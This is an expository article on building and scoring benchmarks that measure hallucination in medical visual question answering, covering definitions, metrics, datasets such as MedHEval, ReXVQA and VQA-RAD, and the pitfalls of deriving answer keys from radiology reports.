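# Building benchmarks to measure hallucination in medical visual question answering

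## Medical visual question answering and what counts as a hallucination

Medical visual question answering (medical VQA) is the task of answering a question about a medical image, such as an X-ray, a CT scan, a microscope slide or an electrocardiogram (ECG) trace. It is attempted by vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. Their answers are usually fluent and often wrong, and some describe organs, lesions or measurements that the image does not contain. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. Since 2024 they have published a series of benchmarks, sets of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule, that aim to measure how often VLMs hallucinate. The resulting figures depend on how the builders score answers and how they define a hallucination, and builders disagree on the definition.

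### From image to score

Most VLMs join an image encoder to a language model. *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (Kalpélbé, Adaambiik and Peng, 2025) surveys the main designs. In MiniGPT-4, one of the simplest, the encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a single layer converts those numbers into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then writes the answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the image, the question and the text so far.

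No step checks the finished sentence against the image. The language model has learned which medical terms tend to appear together, so it can add a second finding only because it usually appears with the first. In the chest X-ray benchmark *MedVH*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) expect longer answers to contain more of these additions. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, found that pattern in their own chest X-ray tests, where outputs with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for outputs without them. However, the prompts that drew long answers also invited more speculation.

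Each item in a benchmark has one or more images, a question, a reference answer that counts as correct, and sometimes answer options. Benchmark builders keep reusing two older datasets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. According to the review *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), VQA-RAD has 3,515 question-answer pairs on 315 images, and SLAKE has 14,028 on 642. Some SLAKE questions need only the image, while others also need outside medical knowledge.

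Closed questions have fixed options, often just yes and no, and are usually scored by accuracy, the share of items on which the model picks the reference answer. Accuracy means little without a baseline. Random choice among five options yields 20%, and a model that always gives the most common answer can do much better. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four VLMs to place mammograms in BI-RADS categories, the standard 0-to-6 scale that guides the next steps in a patient's care. In one of their datasets, 59.4% of the items had the same answer. The best model reached 42.4%, so always giving that answer, without looking at the images, would have beaten all four models.

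Balanced accuracy corrects for cases where some answers are correct more often than others. For yes-or-no questions, it is the mean of sensitivity, the share of "yes" items on which the model answers yes, and specificity, the share of "no" items on which it answers no. If the correct answer is yes for 79 of 100 questions, a model that always answers yes has an accuracy of 79%, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

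The 79–21 split comes from Wang and Li's yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-NeXT answered yes by default, which gave it a hallucination rate of 20.9%, practically the lowest of the six models they tested, but a balanced accuracy of only 50.0%. GPT-5.1 had a worse hallucination rate, 29.8%, but a far better balanced accuracy, 74.2%. Qwen2-VL answered no to most questions, and its sensitivity of 20.8% and specificity of 88.8% average to a balanced accuracy of 54.8%.

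Open questions ask for free-text answers, which are harder to score. Older measures count the words that an answer shares with the reference answer, but word overlap is a poor measure of correctness, since "effusion" and "no effusion" differ by one word. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, can take meaning into account. *MedHEval* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) used a model judge to grade answers from 0 (no hallucination) to 5, and the judge's grades correlated well with those of two human annotators (r = 0.834). The judge gave CheXagent and LLaVA-NeXT 13B almost the same grade, 2.08 and 2.09, although LLaVA-NeXT scored more than twice as high on BLEU, a word-overlap measure.

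A common measure for whole reports is CHAIR, the number of findings in the model's text that are absent from the reference, divided by the total number of findings the model mentions. A text with five findings, two of them unsupported, has a CHAIR of 40%. A model can keep its CHAIR low by mentioning very little, so Chang and colleagues also report recall, the share of the reference findings that the model mentions. RadFM and CheXagent both have a CHAIR of 6.9%, but CheXagent's recall is 34% and RadFM's is 25%.

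### The definition and its boundaries

A hallucination in medical VQA is a statement that the model presents as fact but that the image, the supplied clinical context or medical knowledge does not support. Omissions and suspicions worded as suspicions therefore don't count. A statement can be a hallucination even if nothing contradicts it. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which sets annotation rules for everyday photographs, treats "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, even though the beach may well be in Thailand. The medical counterpart is an exact measurement that cannot be taken from the image.

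A statement's subject determines what it should be checked against. "The left fifth rib is broken" should be checked against the image, "the patient had pneumonia last year" against the supplied history, and "pneumonia can cause consolidation" against medical knowledge. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) generalizes this into a rule that nobody should call a statement a hallucination without first specifying the reference against which it is false.

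Wrong answers and hallucinations overlap a great deal, but they are different. An answer is wrong when it doesn't match the reference answer, whereas a hallucination is a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Reporting a tumour in a clear lung is both. But an answer can also be marked wrong without making an unsupported claim about the patient, because it is less specific than the reference ("an opacity" where the reference is "consolidation"), because the scoring program cannot read it, or because the reference is itself mistaken.

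Researchers disagree on whether an omission, meaning a finding that the image shows but the answer leaves out, counts as a hallucination. Omissions can harm a patient as badly as invented findings can. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) excludes them from its definition. Wang and Li include them, and omissions make up 13,542 of their 44,888 hallucination instances, or 30.2%. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) defines hallucination as coherent output without support in the image or the clinical context, which seems to exclude omissions, but it lists missed findings among its examples.

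It seems better to count omissions separately from hallucinations, mainly because reducing one can increase the other. When Wang and Li combined six models by voting, fabricated findings fell by up to 84.8%, but omissions rose. A single error rate would hide this trade-off. An explicit denial is a statement, not an omission, so "There is no pleural effusion", written about a chest with fluid around the lung, is a hallucination under the definition above. Gu and colleagues, however, count only a false "yes" as a hallucination in their questions about abnormalities.

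A model that declines to answer makes no claim about the patient, so a refusal is not a hallucination either. Refusing is the right response to a blank image, though it is unhelpful when the X-ray is clear. Outputs that contain both a refusal and an answer are harder to classify. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reports a model that received a blank placeholder instead of an ECG, correctly stated that there was no tracing to assess, and then chose option C anyway. A scoring program that reads only the letter would record this as an ordinary answer.

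*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on text, makes the clearest case for taking expressed uncertainty into account. It reserves the word hallucination for confident errors, because an error without a hedge gives the reader no cue to check it. The distinction is especially important in radiology because the reference labels are often uncertain too. Of Wang and Li's 856 chest X-rays, 78 have a definite label of pneumonia and another 68 have an uncertain one, and a model is not penalized for mentioning an uncertain finding. A hedge still has to be justified, since otherwise a model could reach a hallucination rate of zero by putting "possibly" in front of every claim. "Possible pneumothorax" (air around the lung) claims less than "pneumothorax", but an image of a healthy chest gives no reason to mention either.

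A model can also reach the correct answer without using the image, by relying on the wording of the question or choosing the most common diagnosis. This answer is not a hallucination, because it is true, but it shows that the item failed to test what its builders intended. *DrVD-Bench* (2025) found many models better at naming a diagnosis than at recognising the lesion that would support it, which is hard to explain if the diagnosis came from the lesion. Any description of the image that accompanies such an answer is a separate statement, and it can be a hallucination even when the answer is right. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) records detailed ECG findings that models wrote about blank pictures.

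### MedHEval's three types

MedHEval, which Chang and colleagues released in March 2025, divides hallucinations into three types according to where support for the answer fails. A visual misinterpretation is a false reading of the image. In their example, a model reports a spleen that is not there, says the heart is enlarged when it is not, and gives the heart's width as 16 cm. In a knowledge deficiency, the model reads the image correctly but gets the medicine wrong. For example, it recognises consolidation, a region where something other than air fills the lung, but then names asthma as a possible cause. Context misalignment covers answers that ignore the patient's history or other clinical information.

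The benchmark has 15,976 items, which divide as follows.

| Type | Question format | Source datasets | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual misinterpretation | Closed | SLAKE, VQA-RAD, IU-Xray, MIMIC-CXR | 9,197 |
| Visual misinterpretation | Open | MIMIC-CXR | 490 |
| Knowledge deficiency | Closed | MIMIC-CXR | 1,972 |
| Knowledge deficiency | Open | MIMIC-CXR | 2,317 |
| Context misalignment | Closed | MIMIC-CXR with MIMIC-IV | 2,000 |

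IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR are public collections of chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports, and MIMIC-IV holds health records that Chang and colleagues matched to the same patients. Visual items make up 61% of the benchmark, knowledge items 27% and context items 13%. Only the 3,610 closed items from SLAKE and VQA-RAD include other kinds of images, so at least 77% of the benchmark concerns chest X-rays. The open visual items ask for a whole report. For the open knowledge items, GPT-4 wrote the reference answers using passages from a radiology textbook and medical licensing examination material. Chang and colleagues give the number of these items as 2,318 in one place, but their total is correct only with 2,317.

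Some of the eleven models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, performed differently on different types of hallucination. XrayGPT had a middling CHAIR of 12.8% on chest X-ray reports but received 4.78 on the open knowledge questions, where 5 is the worst possible score. LLaVA-NeXT 13B was close to 50% on the closed visual questions and above 80% on the context questions.

That last pair of numbers is somewhat suspect. A typical context item includes a statement that the X-ray shows an opacity at the base of the right lung and that the patient's history includes pneumonia in the lower left lung. The question is whether the opacity is likely related to the pneumonia. Because the item already describes the X-ray finding, a model that reads images badly is at no disadvantage. The reference answer is yes, but no is at least arguable, since the opacity is on the right and the pneumonia was on the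 left.

MedHEval's builders assign a hallucination type to each question when they write it, and nobody examines wrong answers to find their cause. One sample knowledge question asks whether there is moderate-to-severe atelectasis, a partial collapse, in the lower left lung. It is not obvious why this tests knowledge while "Is there evidence of a pneumothorax?" tests vision, and a model that fails the atelectasis question may have misread the image. The three types describe well where support for an answer can fail, but they are less reliable for explaining why a model failed a particular question.

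### Hard cases

SLAKE includes medical facts in three-part form, such as (heart, function, promote blood flow), and the survey *Medical Visual Question Answering* (2021) notes that these allow questions about organ function. If the image shows a liver and the model is asked for the function of the organ shown, the reply "This is the heart. It promotes blood flow" is wrong and contains exactly one hallucination. The first sentence contradicts the image, but the second is true of hearts whatever the image shows.

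Zou and colleagues provide a way to separate the two by breaking a response into its smallest clinical phrases and judging each phrase that the image can confirm or refute. A benchmark that marks only the final answer would probably classify this error as missing knowledge, because the question was about function. If the model had output only "promotes blood flow", nobody could tell whether it had mistaken the organ or the function.

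Suppose a model reports a healed rib fracture that is visible on the X-ray, but that the radiologist left out of the report because it had no bearing on the patient's cough. The image supports the statement, so it is not a hallucination, but most large benchmarks would count it as one because they take their reference from the report. In MedHEval, the CHAIR formula subtracts the findings in the real report from those in the model's text. Wang and Li use labels that software extracted from reports, with the reports themselves as a supplement. Their 22,560 "fabrications" are therefore mentions of findings that the reference lacks, and an unknown share may be visible in the images. Settling such cases requires checking the images again, as Zou and colleagues arranged for a controlled test set in which two radiologists agreed on each label.

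Accuracy is least useful for measuring hallucination when a model gives the right diagnosis but invents the justification. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, on 207 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer. Physicians graded each part. GPT-4V chose correctly 81.6% of the time, slightly more often than physicians working without reference books. In 35.5% of those correct answers, the graders found a flaw in the rationale, most often in the image description (27.2%) and least often in the recalled knowledge (8.9%).

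The model got 38 answers wrong, and about 60 of its correct answers had faulty support, so counting only wrong answers would have missed most of the flawed responses. Some flaws were hallucinations, such as counting three CT images where there were two, but others were gaps in the argument, such as failing to rule out a similar condition. The grading also depended on judgement. When Jin and colleagues had a second physician grade the image descriptions, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

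In mammography tests by Nam and colleagues, MedGemma and InternVL3 both described the same mammogram as normal, although the reference answer was BI-RADS 0, which means that the patient needs further imaging. MedGemma then chose category 1 (nothing abnormal), consistent with its description, and was marked wrong, while InternVL3 contradicted its own description by choosing category 0 and was marked correct. If the reference is right, both models made the same false statement about the breast, but accuracy scoring penalized only the model that reasoned consistently.

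### Why benchmarks count wrong answers

Checking every statement in every answer requires clinicians, or at least a model judge whose grades someone has checked against human grades. Comparing a model's letter choice with an answer key takes a line of code and gives the same result every time. The builders of hallucination benchmarks therefore mostly write questions on which they expect models to hallucinate, and interpret accuracy as resistance to hallucination. Chang and colleagues do this for their closed questions, and Gu and colleagues do it for their multiple-choice questions.

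*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, November 2026) continues this practice. It presents Multi-Med, a set of 1,000 items scored by plain accuracy. A quarter of the items are ordinary questions with no trap, and they count toward the overall score. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, scores 27.0% overall but 18.9% when the ordinary questions are excluded. The paper reports scores for the four question types separately, which lets readers calculate the second figure, but the overall score mixes general competence with resistance to misleading questions.

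Accuracy alone can mislead because it scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Nam and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to every question so that models could decline. On one set of BI-RADS questions, Lingshu-7B was right 12.0% of the time and never declined, so on the other 88% it neither gave the right category nor abstained. Qwen2-VL-7B was right only 2.9% of the time but chose "none of the above" on 62.8% of questions, so it can have asserted a wrong category on at most 34.3%. Lingshu-7B is more accurate but does much worse on false assertions. Still, a model that declines on most mammograms is of little use. To tell judgement from blanket refusal, Nam and colleagues check whether models decline more often when the image is missing, which is impossible if a benchmark records only accuracy.

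Researchers who study text-only models have the same habit, and most of them know it. Kim and colleagues audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues saw the effect of this habit when they re-tested existing methods for detecting hallucinations. The methods flagged hedged answers and admissions of ignorance more often than confident errors, even though readers most need warning of confident errors, which give no sign of being wrong.

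## Turning clinical datasets into questions

Checking answers against a key takes little effort, but creating the key takes clinicians' time, which is expensive. Most builders of medical VQA benchmarks therefore convert material that clinicians produced for another purpose, such as captions, diagnosis labels or radiology reports, into questions. The benchmark's faults depend a good deal on which material they chose.

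### Trainees, outlines, captions and labels

The questions in VQA-RAD come closest to those doctors would actually ask. For *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) took 315 images from MedPix, an open archive of radiology teaching cases. They recruited 15 medical students and clinical fellows to write questions about the images as if to a colleague. Each question had to have a single correct answer that could be determined from the image alone. Because many of the volunteers were still in training, they also saw captions that expert radiologists had reviewed.

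The volunteers then reworded and answered one another's questions, which provided a check on the original answers. The work took 60 hours of specialist time, or about a minute per question-answer pair. Of the 3,515 questions, 1,515 are originals, 733 are rewordings, and 1,267 are versions fitted into templates.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) built *SLAKE* by having physicians outline organs and diseased areas on 642 images from three open datasets before anyone wrote a question. Physicians then picked questions from a list for each body part, such as "Is this a study of the head?", and could amend or rewrite them. The outlines make many answers easy to verify, since an image with an outlined left lung contains a left lung. Liu and colleagues also balanced the yes-or-no questions by asking "Is this a study of the abdomen?" equally often about abdominal images and others. However, only 12%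 of the questions are about abnormalities, and many of the rest ask which organ is visible or where it is, so a good score is weak evidence that a model doesn't invent disease.

*PathVQA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) collected 4,998 pathology images with their captions from two textbooks and an online library, and used a program based on grammar rules to turn the captions into questions. If a caption states that microscopy shows coagulative necrosis, the program generates the question "Does microscopy show coagulative necrosis?" with the answer yes. To create a question with the answer no, it replaces the key phrase with a random phrase of the same grammatical type from another caption. The new phrase is probably false of the image, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

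Captions also contain facts that no image can show. In one example from He and colleagues, the caption "After 1 year of abstinence, most scars are gone" becomes the question "When are most scars gone?" They proofread all 32,799 questions for language errors and inconsistencies, but this check could miss a question like this one because it is grammatical.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) built *OmniMedVQA*, a much larger benchmark, from the labels in 73 image-classification datasets. They wrote question templates for each dataset and used the label as the reference answer. GPT-3.5 then reworded the questions and supplied up to three wrong options. The benchmark has 127,995 items on 118,010 images, although 31% of the items test only whether a model can identify the type of image or the part of the body shown.

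A classification label records only what the dataset's makers wanted to classify. If an X-ray is labeled "pneumonia" and GPT-3.5 generates "pleural effusion" as a wrong option, the label can't confirm that the option is wrong, because many patients have both conditions.

### Hospital reports

A radiology report covers several findings, often with their location and severity, and hospitals hold millions of these reports. *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) describes the most heavily used public collection, MIMIC-CXR. The collection has 377,110 images from a Boston hospital, grouped into 227,835 studies that each have one report. Johnson and colleagues selected patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then added every other chest X-ray those patients had in the same years.

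Researchers have built several large question sets on it. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists MIMIC-CXR-VQA, with 377,000 questions made mostly from templates, and Medical-Diff-VQA, with 700,000 questions that compare two X-rays. The paper criticizes most existing sets for their rigid templates, and its own benchmark uses a language model to write the questions instead.

ReXVQA has about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems, with another 10,000 studies in a private test set. GPT-4o turned each report into bullet points and then into questions. Pal and colleagues went through twelve major versions of the instructions, with radiologists criticizing the output. They gave GPT-4o only the reports, not the images, so that it could not hallucinate findings from the images. As a result, anything missing from a report is also missing from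 the answer key.

### One report, step by step

The following report is invented. A physician in intensive care has ordered a chest X-ray to check a breathing tube, and the radiologist writes:

"Endotracheal tube tip 4 cm above the carina. Small left pleural effusion, decreased since yesterday. Heart size stable. Opacity at the right lung base, likely early pneumonia. No pneumothorax."

Suppose the heart is enlarged, as it was yesterday, and the image also shows a healed rib fracture. The radiologist didn't state either finding, because neither matters for the tube.

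Builders first extract the findings from each report, and they follow different rules for uncertain ones. If a report says "opacity, likely pneumonia", the instructions given to GPT-4 for *PadChest-GR* (2024), a bilingual chest X-ray dataset, would keep the opacity but drop the pneumonia, because they exclude clinical speculation. The rules in *Interpreting Chest X-rays Like a Radiologist* (2025) count "likely" as present, so pneumonia would be a positive finding. The same sentence can therefore produce an item with pneumonia as the reference answer or no pneumonia item at all. The 2025 rules also treat "healed" as absent, so the answer key for a report of a "healed rib fracture" would list no fracture, even though the old break is visible.

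Benchmark builders have to remove comparisons with earlier scans at this stage, because a model cannot detect change from a single image. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar found at least one of 18 comparison keywords, such as "unchanged" or "stable", in 76.3% of MIMIC-CXR reports (*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, 2022). The true share of reports with comparisons is somewhat lower, because the keywords also match phrases such as "emphysematous change", which describes the lung's current state.

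Deleting "decreased since yesterday" from the invented report does no harm, because the small effusion remains. "Heart size stable" is harder to handle because, without yesterday's X-ray, it doesn't show whether the heart is enlarged. A program that reads "stable" as "normal" creates a false reference answer. The radiologist and two medical students who edited a test set for Ramesh and colleagues had to replace such phrases with a description of the heart's current state. A language model that has only the report can't do this and should drop the phrase, but it may drop too much. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), GPT-4 edited MIMIC-CXR reports line by line and sometimes removed a whole section because every line depended on an earlier exam.

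Questions that compare an image with an earlier one are particularly damaging in a hallucination benchmark if filtering misses them. If the question is "Has the effusion decreased?" and the model has only one image, the only honest answer is that it cannot tell. Scoring against the answer key counts that answer as wrong and a lucky guess as correct.

After careful extraction, the findings stand as follows.

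| Finding | Radiologist's words | Status in the key | In the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | "tip 4 cm above the carina" | Present | Present |
| Left pleural effusion | "Small" | Present | Present |
| Opacity, right lung base | "Opacity" | Present | Present |
| Pneumonia | "likely early" | Depends on the rules | Uncertain |
| Pneumothorax | "No pneumothorax" | Absent | Absent |
| Enlarged heart | "Heart size stable" | Unknown | Present |
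| Rib fracture | None | Unknown | Present |

The builder now chooses which findings to ask about. In ReXVQA, 36.1% of the questions test whether a finding is present and 36.5% whether one is absent. In the invented report, three findings can safely be marked present, but only one, the pneumothorax, can safely be marked absent. A builder who needs more absent findings will be tempted to treat every "unknown" as "absent", which here would add two false entries to the answer key.

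Wording the question introduces further errors. A rewording can shift the meaning, as from "Is there a small effusion?" to "Is there a significant effusion?", while the reference answer stays "yes". "Which side is the effusion on?" presupposes an effusion, so it tests location but not whether the model would have found the effusion unaided. The language model writing the question may also add findings that are not in the report. When radiologists reviewed 120 early ReXVQA questions, they found this kind of hallucination in 3.3% of them.

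The options meant to be wrong cause the most trouble because some may also be correct. Suppose the question is "Which of these findings is present?", the reference answer is left pleural effusion, and the other options are pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and a rib fracture. If the image also shows an enlarged heart and a rib fracture, only pneumothorax is wrong, but a model that chooses the enlarged heart still loses the point.

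Questions about absent findings have the opposite requirement, since every wrong option must be a finding that the patient has. A short report lists few of these. If GPT-4o adds pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) as a wrong option, when the radiologist never mentioned it and the patient probably doesn't have it, the question has two correct answers. In their review, Pal and colleagues found that 10.8% of the questions had several valid answers, most often in questions about absent findings, and 6.7% contained leftover comparisons.

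Filtering is the last step. ReXVQA's automatic checks cover the format, the clinical content and possible leaks of patient information, and remove near-duplicate questions. These checks would catch a missing option or a question about an earlier scan, but only a person looking at the X-ray could catch the enlarged heart, because nothing in the report contradicts its use as a wrong option.

Pal and colleagues had radiologists compare 200 questions with their images, and they found one mismatch. A later study of 300 questions, done after the instructions had improved, found only two errors. These are good results, but they count only the faults that people noticed. In the reader study of 200 cases, the best of three radiology residents agreed with the answer key 77.27% of the time. Residents make mistakes, but some of the disagreement could come from errors in the key.

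### When the radiologist doesn't mention a finding

A finding may go unmentioned in a radiology report because it isn't there, because the radiologist missed it, or because it has no bearing on the physician's question. For example, a report on an intensive care X-ray ordered to check a device may leave out an enlarged heart (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, 2026). *CLEAR* (2025), which examines the labels derived from MIMIC-CXR reports, notes that "unmentioned" overlaps heavily with "negative" because radiologists also leave out many normal observations. *Boosting the rule-out accuracy of deep disease detection using class weight modifiers* (2019) checked 150 chest X-rays that software had labelled normal or free of findings and found an abnormality in 6% of them.

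Kobayashi and colleagues measured how often reports omit findings by comparing reports from CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection from Stanford, with radiologists' separate annotations of the same studies. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 32 studies, and the original reports omitted it in 14 of them (43.8%). The omission rate was 38.2% for atelectasis and 11.3% for pleural effusion.

Someone building an answer key needs the reverse figure, how often a finding is present when the report doesn't include it. This rate was highest for effusion. Of the 81 studies without a reported effusion, 16 had one, so a key that marked them all "no effusion" would be wrong 19.8% of the time. The equivalent rates were 9.9% for atelectasis and 7.2% for an enlarged heart. Radiologists rarely left out an effusion, but effusions were so common in this sample that even a low omission rate left many unreported.

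The arithmetic explains how the two rates can diverge. Let *p* be the share of patients who have the finding, *m* the chance that the radiologist doesn't mention it when it is there, and *s* the chance that the radiologist doesn't mention it when it is not there. Among reports without a mention, the share that hide the finding is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a finding, and radiologists don't mention it for 8 of them. If they also don't mention it for 72 of the 80 patients without it, then 8 of the 80 patients with no mention have the finding, or 10%. If radiologists instead routinely rule the finding out in writing, and leave it unmentioned for only 12 of the 80 patients without it, then 8 of the 20 patients with no mention have it, or 40%. A missing mention is therefore the weakest evidence of absence for findings that radiologists usually deny explicitly.

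These errors do not affect all models equally, because a model that misses an effusion gets credit when the answer key omits it too. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that models trained on hospital reports learn to leave out the same findings as the radiologists did, and an answer key with the same gaps would mark those omissions as correct.

The safest rule is to count a finding as absent only if the radiologist wrote that it was absent. But this limits the absent findings to those that radiologists bother to rule out. If a benchmark asks about absences that radiologists rarely record, someone has to look at the images again.

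### Building from annotations automatically

Many of these problems come from converting prose. When a dataset already has structured annotations, such as a diagnosis code or a box around a lesion, a program can copy the reference answer directly. *MedBenchAgent* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the process this way and applies its system to one mammography dataset and two breast ultrasound datasets.

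Language models first propose which tasks the annotations can support, and researchers review the plan. The system then locks the plan so later steps can't change it. Ordinary code derives each reference answer from the annotation, and a language model writes only the question. This removes one risk of ReXVQA's method, where the same model writes both the question and the answer.

Deciding what to ask proved harder than writing the items. Fu and colleagues had listed 21 suitable tasks in advance. Their system proposed 23 tasks, 20 of which were on the list. One of the three rejected proposals was to identify the view from which a mammogram was taken. The name of the view is printed on the image, so a model could answer by reading the text.

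The system produced 16,248 items. Fu and colleagues audited a random 1,000, and 994 passed. Four of the six failures were mammography questions that asked for a BI-RADS category but offered types of finding as options. These four share a template fault that is easy to correct once noticed. The other two were ultrasound diagnosis questions to which the language model had added details that the annotation didn't support. At the same failure rate, the full set would contain about 97 faulty items.

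The listed review materials included the question, the options, the reference answer and the full annotation, but not the image, so the audit measured whether each item agreed with its annotation. If a radiologist had labelled a malignant mass as benign, the code would copy "benign" into the reference answer, and a clearly worded question about the diagnosis would pass all four of the audit's criteria. All 1,000 reference answers met the criterion that the answer must follow from the annotation, but they could have done so even if a tenth of the annotations were wrong. The audit would also miss incomplete annotations. If nobody drew a box around a second lesion, a model that finds it gets no credit.

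Fu and colleagues defend the design by arguing that clinicians' annotations are more trustworthy than another model's judgement. When they blurred the images, the accuracy of four medical VLMs fell by 5.9 to 18.0 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the annotations generally match the images, since otherwise blurring would make little difference, but it cannot show which annotations are wrong. Finding those requires a clinician to re-read the image, or outside evidence such as a biopsy.

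### Which images to include

Even with a perfect answer key, a hallucination rate depends on the mix of images. Suppose a model reports a pneumothorax in 10% of the X-rays that don't have one. It would invent 5 in a benchmark where 50 of 100 X-rays show a pneumothorax, but about 10 in a clinic where 2 of 100 patients have one. Builders can avoid this distortion by including enough normal and abnormal images and reporting results for each group separately. Teaching archives such as MedPix are a poor source of normal images because they usually include cases that have something to teach. MIMIC-CXR overrepresents people ill enough to visit an emergency department.

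Rare diseases can have too few questions to measure accuracy reliably. The mix of topics in ReXVQA roughly follows how often they appear in hospital reports, so lymphoproliferative diseases, a group that includes lymphoma, account for only 0.02% to 0.03% of its questions. That is about ten of the 41,007 questions in the private test set, so a single answer changes the accuracy on them by about ten percentage points.

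Hu and colleagues dealt with imbalance in OmniMedVQA by sampling a smaller share of images for templates that had many. This gives small datasets more weight and lets a benchmark measure performance on unusual conditions, but the overall accuracy no longer reflects the mix of patients in any hospital.

The type of imaging also matters. VQA-RAD has nearly equal numbers of head, chest and abdominal images, whereas ReXVQA has only chest X-rays and so cannot be used to measure hallucination on MRI scans. Even a benchmark with CT and MRI may not test how radiologists use them. VQA-RAD and SLAKE use single slices, but a full scan is a stack of slices that a radiologist scrolls through to decide whether a dark spot is a lesion or a blood vessel.

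Finally, a benchmark can provide less evidence than its number of questions suggests. VQA-RAD has about 11 questions per image, and a model that misreads an image will probably get several of them wrong together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per image and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same image. If we assume for illustration that *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 4, and VQA-RAD's 3,515 questions carry about as much information as 880 independent ones.

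Multiple images of the same patient cause the same problem on a larger scale. Lau and colleagues took one image per teaching case, so every image in VQA-RAD comes from a different patient. MIMIC-CXR averages roughly three and a half studies per patient, and two X-rays of the same chest taken a day apart can look almost identical. A test set should ideally include one study per patient, or at least share no patients with the training set. SLAKE's split keeps all the questions about an image together, but VQA-RAD's original split does not. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses a later split of VQA-RAD to avoid this leakage.

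### Who may use the data

Anyone can download VQA-RAD, but only credentialed users can access MIMIC-CXR. To get access, researchers must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement in which they promise not to share access with anyone else. PhysioNet, the platform that hosts MIMIC-CXR, publishes the full agreement.

The restriction also covers benchmarks made from the data. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell researchers to treat derived datasets as sensitive and to share them only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement. A benchmark builder who writes questions from MIMIC-CXR reports therefore can't post them on a public website with the images. Everyone who wants to run the benchmark has to get credentialed first.

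The agreement also limits which models researchers can test. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) explained that the ban on sharing covers sending data to OpenAI's API or pasting it into ChatGPT. It suggested a Microsoft service instead, provided that researchers opted out of human review. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own computers. Under this newer notice, researchers who use a cloud service must verify that it doesn't keep the data, train on it or let staff look at it, and they should not use the service if they can't.

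The strongest commercial models are therefore often the hardest to test on MIMIC-CXR, and a comparison limited to models that run locally may be a poor guide to the systems most people use. Openly available images avoid this problem but are more likely to have ended up in the models' training data. For ReXVQA, Pal and colleagues partly worked around this by publishing most of the questions but keeping the 41,007 in the private test set for a leaderboard, so that developers can have their models scored without receiving those questions.

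## Drawing questions from published case reports, teaching cases and examinations

Case reports, teaching archives and examinations are the main alternative to hospital data. Much of this material is free to read, so a benchmark built from it can avoid the access rules that govern MIMIC-CXR. The material also comes with explanations, because doctors wrote it to teach other doctors.

### What a published case adds

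A case report usually gives one patient's history, examination, test results and images, followed by the diagnosis and how the doctors reached it. *MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a diagnostic benchmark from 625 such cases, taken from journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) and *The Lancet* and from online collections such as Eurorad, an archive of radiology teaching cases. The average case has 833 words and 2.79 images, whereas a VQA-RAD item has one image and a short question.

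The diagnosis in a published case often rests on a biopsy, an operation or months of follow-up, so the reference answer doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image. This avoids the main weakness of answer keys taken from radiology reports. However, a confirmed diagnosis doesn't establish what the image shows. If a biopsy finds that a mass is lymphoma, the mass may still look the same on a CT scan as several other tumours would. Published cases provide strong reference answers for questions about the diagnosis, but for questions about findings, the benchmark builder has to rely on the figure caption.

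Researchers can use the expert discussion to grade a model's reasoning as well as its answer, as Wei and colleagues did for some of their cases. Rare diseases are also much easier to find in journals than in hospital data. MedReaMM has 180 cases that experts confirmed to involve rare diseases, while a benchmark that follows the mix of conditions in hospital reports may have only a few questions on each rare disease.

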